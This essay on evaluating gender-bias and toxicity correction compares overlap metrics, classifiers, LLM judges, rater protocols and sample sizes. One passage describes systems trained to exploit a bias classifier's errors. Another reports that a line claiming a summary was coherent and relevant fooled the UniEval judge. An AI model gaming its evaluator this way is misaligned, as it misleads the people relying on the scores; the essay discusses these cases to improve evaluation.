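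BLEU also ranked whole systems well in some of the older data. For six systems that rewrote inappropriate arguments, its ranking by content preservation agreed closely with the human one (Kendall's tau of 0.87). This BLEU score compared outputs with the source text, but researchers usually score bias correction against a reference. When BLEU used a reference instead of the source, its correlation with human ratings of single outputs in the same data fell from 0.59 to 0.30. For formality, it fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

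### Detoxification in English and Hindi

Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, used only outputs of real systems, among them GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They covered sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and detoxification in English and Hindi. These are the correlations with rated content preservation for detoxification:

| Metric | English, against source | English, against reference | Hindi, against source | Hindi, against reference |
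|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| METEOR | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| BLEURT | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.46 | – | 0.46 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.25 | – | 0.28 | – |

Every overlap metric correlates less with human ratings when computed against the reference than against the source, and no correlation exceeds 0.23. The learned metrics are somewhat better in Hindi but hardly better in English. Masking the toxic words barely helps, raising BLEU's correlation against the source in English from 0.14 to 0.15.

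The language models don't always outperform the other metrics. In Hindi, GPT-4 is no better than BLEU computed against the source and worse than BERTScore. Llama 3.1 8B is weak in both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.72 that Pauli and colleagues report for a Llama model on detoxification. Their model may have been the larger one, or the deliberate errors in their test set may have been easier to spot than the errors real systems make.

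Mukherjee and colleagues tested overlap metrics only against ratings of content preservation, so their results don't show whether BLEU tracks toxicity removal, the closest counterpart to remaining bias. Among the other measures they tested for this, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of toxicity removal in both languages, compared with 0.36 in English and 0.38 in Hindi for a classifier trained to recognise the target style. The small Llama model reached only 0.20.

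## Bias classifiers and language models as judges

GPT-4's ratings of toxicity removal agreed fairly well with human ratings because the prompt asked about toxicity directly. An evaluator can likewise ask directly whether any bias is left in the output. This check needs no reference text, so an output can pass whether it uses "people" or "humanity". The evaluator can use a list of gendered words, a classifier trained on labelled sentences, or a large language model prompted to judge the output.

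### Lists of gendered words

The simplest program counts words. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* uses a dictionary of masculine terms such as "he" and "man", feminine terms such as "she" and "woman", and neutral terms such as "they" and "person". Each category's score is the number of its terms divided by the number of words in the output. With a long enough dictionary, this method detects the gendered term in "men's perceived idea of hell", which SARI scored the same as "people's perceived idea of hell".

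Counting the remaining gendered words is safer than counting the neutral words a system adds. In one test in that study, when a method steered a model towards neutral sentences, the share of neutral terms rose by 3.40 percentage points, but the share of masculine terms also rose, by 1.11 points.

A word list also flags unbiased text. "Marie Curie shared the prize with her husband" contains two gendered words but no bias. The list would also flag the CORGI-PM comment that the world should belong to people, "not to men and women", which an annotator wrote to correct a sexist line.

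The opposite error, passing biased text, is more serious. "A secretary should be pretty and do as she is told" fails because of "she", but "Secretaries should be pretty and do as they are told" passes. So does the output that turned "Boys are careless" into an insult to people of all gender identities. The neuron study notes that its list may miss subtler bias, and it adds human ratings. But the raters checked only whether each output had the intended gender and kept the main idea, not whether it contained stereotypes.

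For languages with more grammatical gender, researchers can attach a separate list to each sentence. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, did this for translation into Italian with neomorphemes, new word endings that are neither masculine nor feminine. One such ending is "ə". For "The department chair said they might hire new professors", the list has four entries, each with a masculine, a feminine and a new form, such as "direttore", "direttrice" and "direttorə". The program looks for these forms in the output and calculates

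coverage = matched entries / all entries

accuracy = entries matched by the new form / matched entries

Multiplying the two gives the share of all entries for which the system wrote the new form. A separate count covers new endings in the wrong place, such as on the word for "table".

Separating coverage from accuracy helps, because a system can't get a high combined score by avoiding most of the listed words. But the combined score also penalises valid alternatives. For example, a system might write "Chi dirige il dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovə professorə", which begins "Whoever runs the department". This sentence doesn't specify anyone's gender, but "chi dirige" isn't on the list, and if the program matches words wherever they occur, it counts the "il" in "il dipartimento" as a masculine form for the chair. Coverage is then 3/4, accuracy 2/3 and the combined score 1/2.

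*Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) found that at least 20% of the samples in each of its benchmarks went unscored because the translations used synonyms or grammar that didn't match the annotations.

### A classifier for Italian

A trained classifier can recognise neutral phrasings that are not on a predefined list. The Gender-Fair Generation challenge, which Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) describe in *GFG*, uses one to score rewrites of Italian sentences. For example, a system should change "dei laureati" ("of graduates", masculine) to "delle persone laureate" ("of people with degrees"). The classifier labels each rewrite as gendered or neutral, and the score is the percentage labelled neutral.

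An unchanged copy of the source should therefore fail, which is a clear advantage over BLEU. But because the classifier isn't given the source, a system that answered every request with "Grazie" should get close to 100%. Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) give a less extreme example in *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*. If a system translates "I am happy" as "Sono triste" ("I am sad"), the output still counts as a successful neutral translation.

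They also compared the classifier with human labels on translations from English. Three native speakers labelled 200 outputs for each of nine set-ups, and the classifier ranked the set-ups in nearly the same order as they did (Kendall's tau of 0.91). The ranking was fairly easy, though, because three set-ups produced almost no neutral translations and the other six produced them about two thirds of the time.

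The classifier did much worse on single sentences. The study gives only F1 scores, but these are enough to work out approximate counts. The table shows six of the nine set-ups.

| System | Neutral according to people | Neutral according to the classifier | Gendered outputs that the classifier passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Translate | 3 | 48 | 46 of 197 |
| DeepL | 3 | 43 | 41 of 197 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 3 | 47 | 44 of 197 |
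| GPT-4, pairs of gendered and neutral examples | 138 | 164 | 32 of 62 |
| GPT-4, finds the problem words in the English first | 128 | 160 | 35 of 72 |
| GPT-4, translates first and then neutralises | 145 | 169 | 31 of 55 |

The classifier wrongly labelled as neutral about 23% of Amazon's gendered translations, but about half of those from GPT-4 with special instructions. This is probably because many of the GPT-4 translations were partly neutral, with one masculine word left among several neutral ones. If so, the bias that remains in a better system's output is harder to detect, and the classifier will overrate that system more.

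Savoldi and colleagues tested the classifier on sentences from the European Parliament. Its error rate could be different on the challenge's neutral rewriting task, where most of the texts come from university documents. Frenda and colleagues describe their metrics as "only a first attempt".

### The mGeNTE judge

Classifiers of this kind need labelled training data for each language. In *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to do the same job in Italian, Spanish and German. With two of their prompts, the model labelled the whole sentence directly. With two others, it first labelled each phrase about a person, which made all five models they tested more accurate. One prompt of each kind shows the model only the translation, so these two prompts could also be used to score neutral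 rewriting within one language.

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) used this method with mGeNTE, a set of English sentences with gendered and neutral translations into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. The judge receives the English source, the translation and eight worked examples. It lists every phrase in the translation that refers to people and labels each one masculine, feminine or neutral. It then checks each gendered phrase against the source. A masculine phrase is correct only if the English has a cue such as "he" or "Mr", and a person's name doesn't count as a cue. Finally, it labels the whole sentence neutral if every phrase is neutral, and gendered otherwise.

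Piergentili and colleagues gave GPT-4o a Spanish translation about citizens who should not feel swindled or sacrificed. The model labelled "los ciudadanos" ("the citizens") and "se sientan estafados" ("feel swindled") as masculine, and "víctimas sacrificadas" ("sacrificed victims") as neutral. The last label is right, because "víctima" is a feminine noun that can refer to a person of any gender. A program that checked only word endings would probably have labelled it feminine.

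To validate the judge, Savoldi and colleagues had native speakers label 1,000 translations by five language models, 250 in each language, as gendered or neutral. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

| Translations | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, macro-F1 | Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
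| All | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Greek | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

(Qwen's overall accuracy is lower than the average for its four languages, 0.87, so one of its figures is probably wrong.)

This is the best evidence so far that a program can detect leftover gendered wording, but an accuracy of 92% still distorts the results. Suppose the judge passes 92% of neutral outputs and also 8% of gendered ones. If a system's true share of neutral outputs is p, its measured share is

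0.92p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.84p

A perfect system then scores 0.92, and one that never neutralises anything scores 0.08. Systems with true shares of 0.90 and 0.95 score 0.84 and 0.88, a smaller gap but the same order. The order is guaranteed only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every system, which wasn't true of the Italian classifier. The published accuracy for mGeNTE pools the five translation models, so it doesn't show whether the judge was equally reliable for all of them.

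GPT-4o is a closed model that OpenAI can change or withdraw, as it did with the GPT-3 models. Savoldi and colleagues offer Qwen as an open alternative, though its accuracy is about seven points lower.

### What counts as neutral

The judge's labels also depend on a definition that not everyone shares. Italian writers who want to include women can name both sexes, as in "i professori e le professoresse". Frenda and colleagues left such double forms out of their challenge, and the phrase would count as gendered under the mGeNTE rules. In the Polish proofreading data, paired forms make up nearly 78% of the annotators' changes. A judge that applied the mGeNTE rules would fail most of those corrections, even though they follow the Polish guidelines.

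Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Gender*, avoid this problem by using four labels instead of two. Their judge labels a German translation by whether it goes beyond the two genders, names both, names only one or mixes incompatible strategies. They also had to make their own rulings on disputed cases. They accept "Kundschaft" ("clientele") as neutral but not "Schülerschaft" ("student body"), because it visibly contains the masculine "Schüler". They count the pronoun "man" ("one") as masculine, although it is neutral according to some German guides. A judge's label can therefore differ from their human label and still be correct under another guide.

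Their experiment tested whether newer models that reason before answering make better judges, by comparing GPT-5.1, with reasoning, and GPT-4.1, without it, against human labels. Reasoning did not improve accuracy. It did help with translation, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turned 67.1% of the expressions that named both sexes into non-binary ones, compared with 44.3% for DeepSeek-V3. So a model that is better at writing inclusive language is not necessarily better at judging it.

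Di Natale and colleagues chose judges from a different company than the translation models because a judge may score text like its own more highly. A judge may also miss the same biases as the system it evaluates. If both treat a masculine plural as the normal way to refer to a mixed group, the judge will accept it when the system uses it. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since most large models are trained on similar text. The same concern applies to the learned metrics that favour masculine forms. Comparing the judge with human labels is a stronger safeguard, because a bias that both models miss would show up as an error in the judge's labels.

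### A judge and a person rate the same Polish translations

The mGeNTE judge had to choose between two labels. Wróblewska and Żuk gave a more demanding task to their judge, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. It rated the same 114 translations into inclusive Polish as their human evaluator, using the same five criteria and 1-to-5 scale.

| Criterion | Judge, high-BLEU | Judge, low-BLEU | Judge's gap | Person's gap | Rank correlation between judge and person |
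|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.63 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.72 | 0.766 |
| Structure | 3.05 | 1.28 | 1.77 | 1.61 | 0.582 |
| Gender inclusivity | 3.26 | 2.95 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.539 |
| Clarity | 2.61 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.196 |
| Linguistic correctness | 2.40 | 1.84 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.141 |

The judge gave lower marks than the person throughout. Its marks for clarity and correctness also had low correlations with the person's, so the two ranked the translations differently. This matters more for comparing systems than the lower marks do, because a constant difference in strictness would not change which system scored higher.

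This may be partly an effect of the scale. The human evaluator gave nearly every translation a high mark for clarity and correctness, which left few differences for the judge to match. There was also only one human evaluator, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed. The correlation for completeness was high partly because the translations came from the two ends of the BLEU range, where missing content was easy to spot.

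Wróblewska and Żuk suspect that the judge relies on the same similarity of wording that BLEU measures. The clarity scores support this, since the judge's gap between high- and low-BLEU translations is almost twice the human rater's. However, the low-BLEU translations also left out a great deal, and the judge may have given them lower clarity scores for that reason. On gender inclusivity, the criterion that matters most for bias correction, the judge's gap is only half the human rater's, so there is little sign that similarity of wording inflated those scores.

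A correlation of 0.539 is useful for comparing averages over many sentences but too low to trust the judge's mark for any single one. Counting forms may be more informative than a mark out of 5, because a single mark for inclusivity combines unchanged words with faulty forms, which a developer would fix in different ways. The human evaluator found 239 words in the high-BLEU translations that needed an inclusive form. The model left 51 of them unchanged and gave another 38 a faulty form, such as a misspelt ending. (The published table gives 11.7% for the faulty forms, but 38 of 239 is 15.9%.)

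### Stereotypes in neutral words

All these methods mainly test the form of the language. None of the validation studies measured how often a judge finds a stereotype expressed without gendered words. Under the mGeNTE rules, the sentence about pretty and obedient secretaries would count as neutral in English. Testing form is enough for someone who wants to replace masculine plurals in official documents, but not for CORGI-PM, where annotators often had to respond to what a sentence claimed.

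One could train a classifier on the broader question. The 2025 Chinese contest produced some classifiers of this kind, because teams also had to detect biased sentences. The organisers could have run the best one on every team's corrections. But it was scored on ordinary sentences, and corrected ones may be harder to classify. It might also flag a good correction that keeps the sexist line and adds a comment. A language model could at least take the comment into account if the prompt explained that some corrections work this way.

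Prompting a judge to look for stereotypes is easy, but validating it is harder because people agree less about stereotypes than about whether a translation is neutral. The Italian evaluators agreed almost perfectly on neutrality (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89). Raters in the Wikipedia study agreed much less about bias, although on a different measure. If people often disagree about whether a sentence is biased, a judge can't match all of them, and its accuracy will depend on whose labels it is compared with.

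### Training a system to pass the test

A classifier's scores become less trustworthy once developers train a system to raise them. Suppose they reward a system whenever the Italian classifier labels its output as neutral. Changing the last masculine word in a sentence that already passes would earn no extra reward, and the classifier passed about half of GPT-4's unfinished attempts. If the reward ignores the source sentence, the system could also learn to remove mentions of people. The classifier's scores would rise in both cases, but its old validation results would no longer apply, because they came from systems that had not learned to exploit its errors.

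Developers can limit this by training with one classifier and testing with another, and by collecting new human labels for the trained system's outputs. They also need a separate check that each output keeps the meaning of its source. Requiring outputs to pass both tests excludes copies of the biased source, which fail the bias test, and outputs like "Grazie", which fail the meaning check.

The meaning check needs validation too. In the Italian study, the evaluators agreed only moderately on whether neutral translations were acceptable in both fluency and meaning (an intraclass correlation of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). One translation replaced "journalists" with "people working in journalism". Two evaluators found it borderline, mainly because the translation repeated "people", while the third rejected it, partly because someone can work in journalism without being a journalist.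 In the neuron study, two annotators disagreed even on the yes-or-no question of whether the steered rewrites kept the main idea. One answered yes for all of them, and the other for only 85.9%.

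## What evaluators should report

For each system, evaluators should report the percentage of outputs that have no remaining bias, the percentage that are coherent, and the percentage that keep the rest of the source's meaning. A single combined score would not show which of these a system fails on.

The evaluator should also report the joint success rate, which is the share of outputs that pass all three tests at once. Readers can't work this out from the separate percentages. If 60% of outputs are unbiased and 60% are coherent, then anywhere from 20% to 60% may be both. The share is 60% if the same outputs pass both tests, and 20% if every output that fails one test passes the other. With three pass rates a, b and c,

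max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ joint success rate ≤ min(a, b, c)

so a system that gets 80% on each criterion may have produced a usable sentence in as few as 40% of cases.

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, showed that averaging each score separately can rank a fake system above real ones. They built a fake system for changing a sentence's formality, which copies its input 40% of the time and otherwise outputs a random sentence in the target style. The copies score well on meaning, the random sentences score well on style, and both are fluent. The geometric mean of the system's average scores for meaning, style and fluency was 58.9, slightly better than two published systems with 58.7 and 58.5. When Krishna and colleagues multiplied the three scores for each sentence before averaging, the fake system fell to 7.3, while the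 published ones got 20.0 and 18.6. Only 3 of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed had combined the scores sentence by sentence.

The same study compared two versions of a real system, using a classifier to score style and people to judge the rest. One version produced more outputs in the right style (79.3% against 71.3%) but had a lower joint success rate (28.0% against 41.3%) because it changed the meaning more often.

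### The unchanged input and the human reference

Every results table needs a row for the unchanged input and a row for the human reference. *MultiParaDetox* (2024), which covers detoxification in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, includes both. Its joint score multiplies measures of non-toxicity, similarity to the source and fluency. In Russian, the unchanged input had a joint score of 0.247, higher than a Llama model's 0.195, even though Llama scored 0.896 for non-toxicity and the unchanged input only 0.244. The unchanged input had perfect scores for similarity and fluency, so its joint score comes almost entirely from the classifier's non-toxicity score for unedited toxic text. Llama's similarity score was 0.285, which may mean that it changed the content or just that it reworded a lot.

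In another of the three languages, the human references scored 0.224 and an unchanged copy of the toxic original scored 0.195. Those rows show that the measure barely separates a human correction from the toxic text. Without them, a reader would take a score of 0.2 as a sign of a poor system.

The human row also shows how high a score can reasonably go. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), the human references' joint score averages 0.608 over nine languages but ranges from 0.201 to 0.790. A system that scores 0.25 would beat the human references in one language and get less than a third of their score in another.

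Blind raters should judge both rows too, with the unedited sources and the human corrections shuffled in among the outputs. Nobody can tell how much bias the four GPT-3 systems removed because there are no such ratings for them.

The reference always gets a perfect score on overlap metrics, so it is more informative to report how a second person's correction scores against the first person's. Few test sets allow this, but for mGeNTE, Savoldi and colleagues had three professional translators per language neutralise the same 200 sentences, so evaluators can score each translator against the other two.

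### If the table includes overlap scores

An evaluator who reports BLEU, METEOR or ROUGE should give each score twice, once against the reference and once against the source. If two outputs both have a BLEU of 0.77 against the reference, but one has 0.93 against the source and the other has 0.60, the first stayed much closer to the source wording. iBLEU and SARI combine the two comparisons into one number, but separate columns let the reader see how much the system changed.

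The table should also name the tokeniser, the program and its version, and the number of references, since tokenisation alone may have pushed the Chinese contest's BLEU scores close to zero. These details fit on one line. In *What the Harm?*, a study of gender bias in translation, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) give the settings of their BLEU program as "nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp". This shows that they used one reference, distinguished capitals and chose the tokeniser "13a", and it leaves out only the version number.

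Evaluators should report precision and recall as well as the score that combines them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cut off the ends of human-written summaries and found that BERTScore's precision rose while its recall fell. The combined score did not drop, although the summaries had lost part of their content.

### What to ask the raters

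Yes-or-no questions are enough to calculate joint success. These would do for gender bias:

| Criterion | Question | Does the rater see the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual bias | Does this text contain an unfair or unnecessary assumption about people because of their gender? | No |
| Coherence | Is this text grammatical, and does it read naturally? | No |
| Meaning preservation | Apart from the bias, does the rewrite keep the content of the original? | Yes |

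Raters should answer the question about bias before they see the source, because any visible change may look like a success next to a crude original. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) analysed detoxification data in which native speakers saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more toxic one, or neither. This is a good test of whether a system improved the text, but a rewrite can be less biased than the original and still be biased.

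Raters need the source text to judge whether a rewrite preserves its meaning. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that they must allow for the intended change, and that damage from a large shift in style should count for less than a change in unrelated content. The instructions therefore need to explain what the system was supposed to remove and include a rule for sentences like "Girls are bad at science", which have little content left once the bias is removed. An evaluator could count any statement on the same subject as preserving the meaning, or leave such sentences out of the meaning score, as long as the paper explains the choice.

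Evaluators who prefer a graded scale should publish the wording of every point, which end is good and where a pass begins. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gendered writing styles in prompts, reports most of this. Its raters, who did not know which style each rewritten prompt was in, judged whether it still described the same task, from 1 ("fundamentally different things") to 5 ("identical task"). Scores of 3 to 5 counted as broadly preserving the task, and 4 to 5 as highly similar. The same ratings can give quite different pass rates under those two thresholds, so evaluators should choose one before looking at the results.

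### Who the raters are

Evaluators should report how many raters they used, how they recruited and trained them, the raters' native languages and, for gender bias, their genders. They should also say whether any rater wrote the references or built the system. These details are often missing. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences for 20 items that a human evaluation should report. More than half of the papers reported 7 or fewer, and only about half included the guidelines for raters. The papers concern longer texts than single corrected sentences, but there is little reason to expect better reporting in bias correction. An earlier checklist in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) covers much the same information, along with a discussion of what raters need to know and whether the people chosen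 know it.

In bias correction, it also matters who the raters are because the bias harms some people and not others. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found only 24 that used people to measure bias, mostly as expert checkers. In their own experiment, 88 participants corrected the output of Google Translate so that it referred to a woman or to a man. Correcting the feminine versions took about twice as long. The difference in BLEU between the two genders correlated at only −0.19 with the difference in editing, so it was a poor guide to the extra work. An evaluator of bias correction could measure this work by asking people to finish correcting each output and recording how much they change.

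### When raters disagree

Evaluators should report rater agreement for each criterion, because a single overall figure would hide the differences between criteria. In the Wikipedia study, agreement was highest for fluency and lowest for meaning. Each rater's results are also useful. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, the two annotators disagreed about meaning and also about the method's effect. Compared with the baseline, the share of rewrites that preserved meaning rose by 2 points in one annotator's ratings and fell by 7.5 points in the other's.

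Low agreement can mean that the instructions were unclear or that people really do differ about what is biased. Mei and colleagues warn that an agreement score mixes the two. A small pilot can help to separate them. If raters agree after discussing the sentences they disagreed on, better instructions will probably solve the problem. If they understand each other and still disagree, the evaluator should report the disagreement rather than train the raters to agree. Raters who misunderstood the task should be handled differently. *It's How You Ask* dropped one of its four annotators for that reason, and reported both the exclusion and the agreement among the other three (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45).

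The rule for combining ratings can change the result more than the choice of system does. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of three raters independently has a 30% chance of seeing bias in any given output. Then 78% of outputs pass if the majority decides, but only 34% pass if one objection is enough to fail an output. A majority vote is a reasonable default, but evaluators should also report the share of outputs to which no rater objected, since a lone objector may have noticed something the others missed.

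### Separate results for wording and stereotypes

Evaluators should label in advance whether each source contains biased wording, such as "fireman", or implies a stereotype, such as the remark about pretty and obedient secretaries. A system may handle one kind of bias well and the other badly.

*Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (Savi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can hide. English-to-Hindi systems often lose a person's gender because some Hindi constructions don't mark it. The study tested two remedies. The cautious one picks a candidate translation without such a construction, and the stronger one can add a word such as "woman". Neutral rewriting has the opposite aim but the same evaluation problem. Two raters judged 150 sentences, 50 of each of three types, without knowing which translation was which.

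The stronger remedy raised the share of translations that preserved gender from 10.3% to 81.3%, but average fluency fell from 4.36 to 3.37 on a 5-point scale. The cautious remedy raised the share by only 8.3 percentage points, with almost no loss of fluency. Raters preferred the original system overall in 42.3% of cases and the stronger remedy in 39.3%, so the two appear about equally good. But the stronger remedy reduced fluency by 1.90 points when the clue to gender came late in the sentence and by only 0.09 when it was explicit. A developer could therefore use it only for explicit cases, an option the average does not reveal.

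### How many sentences to rate

The 95% confidence interval for a percentage extends about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side, where p is the measured share and n is the number of sentences. With 200 sentences and a rate of 50%, the margin is 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 57%. With 100 sentences the margin is 10 points, and with 800 it is 3.5. Results for wording and stereotypes need enough sentences in each group. Having three people rate every sentence makes each label more reliable, but the sample size is still 200 sentences.

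Comparing two systems can take fewer sentences if both correct the same ones. Suppose their true joint success rates are 50% and 60%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With separate sentences, this takes about 390 per system. With shared sentences, it takes about 155 if the systems differ in success on no more than a fifth of them, but about 390 if they differ on half. A system that edits cautiously and one that rewrites freely will often succeed on different sentences, so an evaluator comparing them should plan for the larger number.

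This kind of calculation, called a power analysis, is rare. None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues checked used one to choose the sample size, and only 9% reported any statistical measures for their ratings. The median sample was 170, and at that size a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points.

### A specimen report

The figures in this example are invented. A test set has 200 sentences, 100 with biased wording and 100 with implied stereotypes. The light editor changes a word or two, and the free rewriter often recasts the sentence. Three blind raters answer the questions above, and the majority answer is used.

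| Text (invented figures) | Unbiased | Coherent | Meaning kept | Average of the three | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source unchanged | 5% | 96% | 100% | 67% | 5% |
| Light editor | 52% | 95% | 97% | 81% | 49% |
| Free rewriter | 82% | 88% | 68% | 79% | 56% |
| Human reference | 92% | 95% | 91% | 93% | 84% |

| Text (invented figures) | BLEU against reference | BLEU against source | Joint success, biased wording | Joint success, stereotypes |
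|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source unchanged | 0.74 | 1.00 | 2% | 8% |
| Light editor | 0.77 | 0.93 | 80% | 18% |
| Free rewriter | 0.35 | 0.33 | 60% | 52% |
| Human reference | 1.00 | 0.74 | 92% | 76% |

The light editor scores much higher than the free rewriter on BLEU against the reference, but only 0.03 higher than an unedited copy. It also does better than the free rewriter on coherence, meaning and the average of the three percentages. That average is a poor measure, though, because an unedited copy scores 67%. The free rewriter does better by 30 points on bias and by 7 on joint success.

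The free rewriter's overall lead of 7 points may be chance. Suppose that, among the sentences with biased wording, the light editor alone succeeds on 30 and the free rewriter alone on 10, while among the stereotypes the light editor alone succeeds on 6 and the free rewriter alone on 40. The overall lead has an interval of about 8 points either way, which includes zero. But the light editor's lead of 20 points on biased wording and the free rewriter's lead of 34 on stereotypes each have an interval of about 12 points either way, so both are unlikely to be chance. The overall lead is small because these two leads partly cancel.

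The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of sentences. If 80% of the test set had biased wording, the light editor would lead by 68% to 58%. The two would tie if that share were about 63%. The light editor is better for replacing masculine job titles in official documents. The free rewriter is better for remarks like those in CORGI-PM, but a person would have to check its output, because it loses part of the meaning in about a third of the sentences.

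### Where overlap is still useful

Overlap works well as a regression test, which checks that a software change hasn't broken anything. After an update that shouldn't affect the corrections, a developer can compare the new outputs with the old ones. The score should be 1.00, and if it isn't, the developer can read the sentences that differ. The metric doesn't measure bias, but that doesn't matter when comparing two outputs of the same system.

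Overlap scoring also suits tasks with very few acceptable answers, such as replacing "he" with "they" under a fixed style guide, as long as the evaluator also reports the score of an unedited copy of the input.

BLEU against the source can reveal excessive rewriting when a system's score is compared with the score for human corrections. In the specimen, the annotators' corrections score 0.74 and the free rewriter's outputs 0.33, so the system changes far more than the annotators did. This is a reason to check carefully whether the outputs preserve the meaning, but it doesn't prove a fault, since a system may need more words than an annotator to deal with the same stereotype.

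A very low overlap score can also expose outputs that a language model wrongly rates highly. He et al. tested UniEval, a metric that puts yes-or-no questions about a summary to a language model, by replacing the summaries with a line declaring that the answer was yes and that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. This line scored 0.905 on UniEval, higher than human summaries (0.864), while ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126. However, ROUGE doesn't reliably detect every fault, because it was among the metrics that failed to penalise cut-off summaries properly.

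### The cost objection

A developer who tries ten versions of a system in a week can't have people rate them all. Automatic scores can guide daily work, and people can rate only the versions whose results go into a paper.

Evaluators can also collect human ratings on a large scale. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), a contest in nine languages, used automatic and manual evaluation of style, content and fluency. According to Protasov and colleagues, the resulting data set has human scores for 16,600 outputs from 20 systems.

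*What the Harm?* provides figures for estimating the cost of human ratings. Its participants took an average of 2 hours and 27 minutes to check 250 translated sentences and make them feminine where necessary, or about 35 seconds per sentence. At the rates the study assumes for professional translators, this work costs between €177 and €203. If rating a sentence takes as long as correcting one, the ratings for the specimen report, with 200 sentences, four rows and three raters, would take about 24 hours and cost between €1,700 and €1,950. This estimate is rough because answering three questions may be quicker or slower than editing, and pay differs between countries.

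A small team could do the following for about a third of that:

- Choose 100 sentences, half with biased wording and half with implied stereotypes.
- Shuffle together the sources, the human references and the outputs of two systems.
- Have two people who didn't build either system answer the three yes-or-no questions.
- Publish the questions, each rater's results, the joint success rates and all the outputs.

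The intervals would be about 10 points either way overall and 14 within each group, too wide to distinguish two good systems. This version can still show whether a system does much better than copying and whether it fails on stereotypes, which no overlap score can show. If money is short, rating one system fewer is better than dropping the sources or the references. A team with a larger test set could use its 100 labelled sentences to validate a language-model judge, then use the judge to label the rest.

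Writing up the annotation protocol takes very little effort. Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of theirs into one paragraph, which they offer as a minimum template. The agreement figures in that paragraph don't match those elsewhere in their paper, so even a short write-up needs checking. A team that can't afford any human ratings can still report the share of sentences its system left unchanged and publish its outputs for other researchers to rate later. It should then claim only that its corrections resemble the references.
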